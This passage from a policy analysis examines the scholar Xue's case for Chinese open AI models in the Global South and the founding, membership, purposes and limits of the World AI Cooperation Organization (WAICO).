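Xue accuses other suppliers of offering "empowerment in name, dependence in fact" (名为赋权、实为依附). In the October essay he writes that technology giants from the exporting countries invest in the Global South to lock in the underlying systems. He proposes that China instead offer high-quality open models, which other countries can adapt to their own languages, cultures and ethics while keeping control.

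The Chinese offer can look much like the one he criticises. Yao describes Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a sovereign AI system covering every layer of the technology. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its part of the system on Chinese AI chips and Chinese models from DeepSeek, and Malaysia's national AI platform uses adapted models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Malaysia may control its data, but it still needs Chinese suppliers for new chips and better models. Yao warns in the same report against cooperation that stops at buying equipment or short-term training, or that creates new dependency.

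Part of the charge does not apply to open models. Once a government or company has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can run the model on its own machines and retrain it for a local language. The supplier cannot switch off that copy or raise its price. Customers who use a closed American model over the internet lack this protection.

But Chinese "open" models are not open enough to fully support Xue's argument. Colville (2026), in *Surrounding American AI from the South*, notes that Chinese developers generally release the weights but not the training data, so users can modify a model but cannot rebuild it or see what it was trained on. Many customers also use Chinese models through the developer's own online service, which leaves them as dependent as the customers of an American company. In Indonesia, price seems to matter more than independence.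 A researcher at a think tank there told Colville that local developers consider Anthropic's Claude the better model but "always choose the cheaper one". These are reasons to judge each contract, whatever the supplier's country, by what the buyer could still do if the supplier left.

The cultural argument has a similar gap. If a model trained mostly on English text defines other people's cultures for them, a model trained under China's content rules may do so too. Retraining can add Amharic or Malay, but it may not restore what the original developer filtered out. Xue does not discuss this in the essay. He also does not say how capable a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, although he fears AI-assisted weapons design and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. His own institute warned in a November 2025 report that the risk of people misusing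 open models had risen significantly.

Some of these countries worry about dependence without naming a particular supplier. At a forum in Cairo, former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf said AI could deepen the Global South's reliance on outside software, data, computing power and knowledge, according to Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). He recommended joint research and training, and applications in local languages. Beijing has moved partway towards this view. In People's Daily in November 2026, Wan Zhe of Beijing Normal University called for a shift from short courses abroad to a steady local supply of trained people, with Chinese project teams teaching local staff to install, run and repair systems during construction.

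Xue's favourite example of practical benefit is MAZU, an early-warning system for dangerous weather that China's meteorological agency launched at the same 2025 conference as the Action Plan. He writes that it was in place in 30 countries by October 2026 and that such work strengthens support for China's governance proposals. Flood warnings are useful whoever supplies them, but the number of weather services that can run and change MAZU without Chinese help would be better evidence against dependence than the number of countries where it is installed.

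## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is a treaty organisation, so a government that wants to take part has to sign the founding agreement and then approve it at home. A government can praise the Initiative, the Declaration or the Action Plan without doing either. China completed both steps within sixteen months of proposing the organisation.

### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang announced the proposal at the opening of WAIC on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A day later, Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) quoted unnamed sources who said China wanted a platform to help the Global South build capacity, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China's larger aim was for countries to align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and "gradually form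 a global framework and international standards for AI governance", according to the same report.

Xi took the plan to the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 16 July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a senior official from the Russian president's office among the representatives. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists the other 28 countries as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African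 countries and twelve Asian countries.

In October Xue correctly counted eight more members. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania the next day. The total has since risen by one. On 9 November foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of 38 founding members without naming the newest, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* ("Foreign ministry: more countries are welcome to join WAICO", 2026).

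China was the first to ratify the agreement, by a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee on 6 November. The Russian news site Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted it. In his remarks, Guo still referred to WAICO's "preparatory process" (筹建进程) and promised to get the organisation into operation. The "founding" in July was therefore the signing of a treaty, and the organisation was still being set up four months later.

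### Stated purposes and powers

According to the foreign ministry's summary, the agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The agreement also covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("WAICO will focus on three areas of work", 2026), a brief by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai that draws on state television.

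The brief gives the fullest public account of what WAICO will do. WAICO's priority will be capacity building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source development, support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. Members remain free to work with anyone else, and joining will not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development.

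As described, the organization is closer to a development agency and a marketplace than to a regulator. Neither the ministry's summary nor the brief mentions any power to inspect AI developers, write binding rules or penalise a member. Safety is part of the stated purpose but not one of the three areas of work. Those areas also omit the 2025 ambition to form international standards, which China may have dropped to attract members or left for later.

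### The missing middle layer

In the October essay, Xue argues for WAICO by pointing to defects in the existing kinds of governance. He says that the UN has legitimacy but cannot carry out decisions efficiently, that summits set agendas but bind no one, and that self-regulation by companies is flexible but lacks public accountability. He concludes that the world lacks a "middle layer" (中间层) with both legitimacy and the ability to act, and calls WAICO an important step towards one.

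His view of the UN is the best supported of these premises. In the July interview that Pekingnology translated, he traced the UN's legitimacy to its 193 member states and its power to convene them. He said a country that refuses to implement a UN measure will face moral condemnation. That is a modest sanction, and the UN's new panel and dialogue on AI assess and discuss rather than run programmes. But other parts of the UN do practical work. China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) reports that one result of WAIC 2026 was a UN framework for governing industrial AI, which Chinese and British institutions helped to develop. The UN is also short of resources partly because its members choose not to provide them. WAICO would avoid this problem only if its members paid more willingly, or if China paid for most of it and accepted the suspicion that would follow.

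Xue is right that summits bind no one, but WAICO is a poor remedy if it also avoids binding its members. As a standing organisation, though, it can keep the same staff working on the same project for years, while each AI summit has a new host with new priorities.

Xue argues that voluntary promises leave AI companies answerable to nobody outside the industry. WAICO will answer to governments, which is an improvement in principle. But its announced tasks do not include supervising AI companies, so it would not close this gap either.

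Even if all three premises hold, they show only that something is missing. WAICO has about a fifth as many members as the UN and fewer than half as many as signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, so it has less legitimacy than either. Its ability to act is still untested. The argument is strongest for training and technology projects, where a group of willing countries can achieve a lot without everyone else. It is much weaker for rules on the most advanced models, because those rules need the consent of the countries that build the models.

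### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

Xue told People's Daily that it is "a complete misconception" to think WAICO is meant to replace the UN in certain areas. In his view, the UN supplies convening power and legitimacy, and WAICO complements it by turning ideas into action.

Xue supported the UN's process before WAICO existed. At a March 2026 consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, he called the dialogue "both timely and important", according to Tsinghua University. He said that managing risk and promoting development belonged to the same agenda, and he wanted national and regional approaches to work together better to reduce fragmentation and build trust. The university's account of his remarks does not mention WAICO, although China had proposed it eight months earlier.

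There is good evidence that WAICO is not a direct challenge to the UN. Its agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but his attendance does not establish a formal link between the two organizations. According to the Yicai brief, WAICO's members will explore cooperation with the UN, so the terms are not yet settled.

WAICO is more likely to strain small governments than to replace the UN. A small government has few officials who understand AI, and each new organisation needs some of their time. If WAICO and the UN both run training programmes, they may compete for the same trainees, donors and ministers, even if neither intends harm. Xue's answer addresses WAICO's purpose but not this practical problem.

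### What Xue wants it to do first

Xue has proposed a programme for WAICO that puts much more weight on safety than the official one. WAICO has not adopted his proposals.

He would start with a technical framework for mutual recognition of safety evaluations. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and a regulator in Brazil wants to rely on the result without repeating the test. The two countries would first have to agree on what the test measures and what result counts as dangerous. They would then need a way to check that the laboratory was competent and independent of the developer.

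Companies already use a simpler version of this. China Economic Net reports that SGS, a Swiss inspection firm, certified Huawei in March 2026 under an international standard for managing AI, covering nearly 100 sites. But that standard concerns how a company manages its AI work, so the certificate doesn't show foreign regulators whether a particular model is dangerous. The same article lists getting foreign regulators to trust test reports among the remaining hurdles.

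Xue chose this task because he thinks it has the broadest international agreement and its political sensitivity is manageable. Yet earlier in the essay he calls AI safety highly sensitive and complains that research institutes have split between rival camps. He may mean that countries can agree on testing methods more easily than on results. Membership would still be an obstacle. He says only China and the United States have the full range of AI technology, and the United States is outside WAICO. Recognition among the current members would mostly mean other countries accepting Chinese tests of Chinese models. That could help a health ministry in Tanzania choose a system, but it would not let anyone check Chinese findings against American ones, which is the problem Xue wants to solve.

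His other starting point is large-scale training in using open models, building on the worldwide popularity of Chinese ones. This has the best chance of happening because it is close to WAICO's official priority. Xue wants measurable results. The number of people trained is the easiest to count, but a better measure would be how many of them can later run and adapt a model without help.

Xue also wants WAICO's first working groups to take up the dangers on his October list: weapons design, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He says these subjects have the firmest basis for consensus and the most urgent need for technical cooperation, and he wants scientists to have channels for working together that geopolitical disputes cannot close. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists build weapons, but sharing the evidence is harder. American companies hold much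 of the knowledge about what frontier models can do, and they would be reluctant to give it to a working group that included Russia and Iran.

### Division of labour and "interface rules"

In the same essay, Xue divides AI governance among several kinds of institution but gives WAICO no place of its own. Each job he suggests for it falls at least partly within another institution's responsibilities.

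| Type of work | Who leads in Xue's division of labour | What he also asks WAICO to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity building | The UN | Train people to use open models |
| Technical standards and mutual recognition | Standards bodies and research institutes | Build a framework for recognising safety evaluations |
| Highly sensitive issues | The great powers and small groups of countries | Set up working groups on weapons, infrastructure and loss of control |

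The overlap in the last row is less certain, because Xue may regard those dangers as too widely accepted to be highly sensitive. The other two overlaps are clear. He could reply that WAICO would carry out what the UN and the standards bodies agree on, as a middle layer should. He would then need to explain who gives WAICO its instructions, and what happens when its members prefer a test that the standards bodies have not approved.

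Xue sees the general difficulty. He writes that the layers need "interface rules" (接口规则), meaning agreed ways for one institution to use another's work.

He does not supply those rules, but other fields offer partial models. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, which gives the work of standards bodies legal weight without every government having to negotiate the details. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent for turning a bargain between great powers into a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, other countries negotiated changes, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968. Both methods depend on a forum that includes the main rivals, as the UN does but WAICO does not.

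For the near future, Xue puts much of his hope in talks between Washington and Beijing. Once they have set up the risk-notification channel, he wants them to move on to managing competition and spreading the benefits of AI. Pekingnology wrote that the two governments reportedly planned to meet in mid-September 2026 for the first bilateral talks devoted to AI safety in Donald Trump's second term. In his essay of 8 October, however, Xue still described the first round as upcoming and said that the two presidents would soon meet and discuss AI. The two governments had not yet agreed to the channel he was forecasting.

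If it does come about, interface rules will matter immediately. For example, an American developer might discover that its new model can break into a common type of hospital software, and Washington might warn Beijing. Indonesian hospitals running the same software would remain exposed unless the two governments had already agreed who would pass on the warning and how much detail to include.

### A new mechanism without the West

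Xue complains that the growing number of AI mechanisms has made governance more fragmented, but he defends another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* ("Global AI governance depends on action", 2026), a commentary in the Chinese state press, also cites fragmentation as one argument for WAICO.

Xue blames overlap and poor coordination, so a new body could reduce the problem if it brought the others together. But WAICO does not merge or replace any existing institution and has no authority over those outside it. At WAIC 2026 China also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. If these centres and WAICO train the same officials separately, they will add to the overlap Xue complains about.

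China Economic Net cites a 2024 UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. WAICO can do most about representation, because many of its members have had little influence over AI rules elsewhere. It may also help with implementation if its projects work. Its claim to improve coordination is the weakest of the three, although Xue's argument about fragmentation depends most on coordination.

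Xue also faults the international network of safety institutes for excluding others, but The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* points out that no Western country signed the WAICO agreement in July. He has a reasonable defence, since China invites all countries to join WAICO and Western governments have so far chosen to stay out. Still, the invitation comes on Chinese terms. The agreement commits members to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a slogan that Beijing has long used for its Belt and Road programme and that few Western governments would want to endorse. WAICO therefore lacks the United States, just as the network lacks China.

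Beijing has meanwhile looked for support from Western business. In October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told an advisory board of foreign executives and academics, chaired by Apple's Tim Cook, that he welcomed their participation in developing WAICO. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that the board members praised China's progress in AI and promised to stay committed to its market, but it mentions no promise about WAICO.

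The Decoder calls the organisation China's clearest attempt yet to build a parallel system of AI governance outside Western influence. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) similarly describes the conference as part of a pitch for a non-Western order, especially to the Global South. Thome adds that little is known about WAICO so far and suggests watching whether it attracts more members.

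The membership and the 2025 plan for international standards give this reading some support. But a parallel order needs its own rules, and WAICO has announced none. Its members can still work with Western governments and companies, and countries such as Brazil and Indonesia have good reason to. More signatures would show that China's offer is attractive, but not whether WAICO is a rival system. A better test will be whether WAICO writes separate technical standards or helps its members use and shape the existing international ones.

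Members give more ordinary reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, gave a practical argument for bodies like WAICO in his interview with China Economic Net, though he did not discuss WAICO directly. He said that countries that cannot build a regulatory framework from scratch "can take ready-made solutions from others that suit them". Critics who fear the spread of Chinese rules would worry less about this if WAICO let members choose among solutions from several countries.
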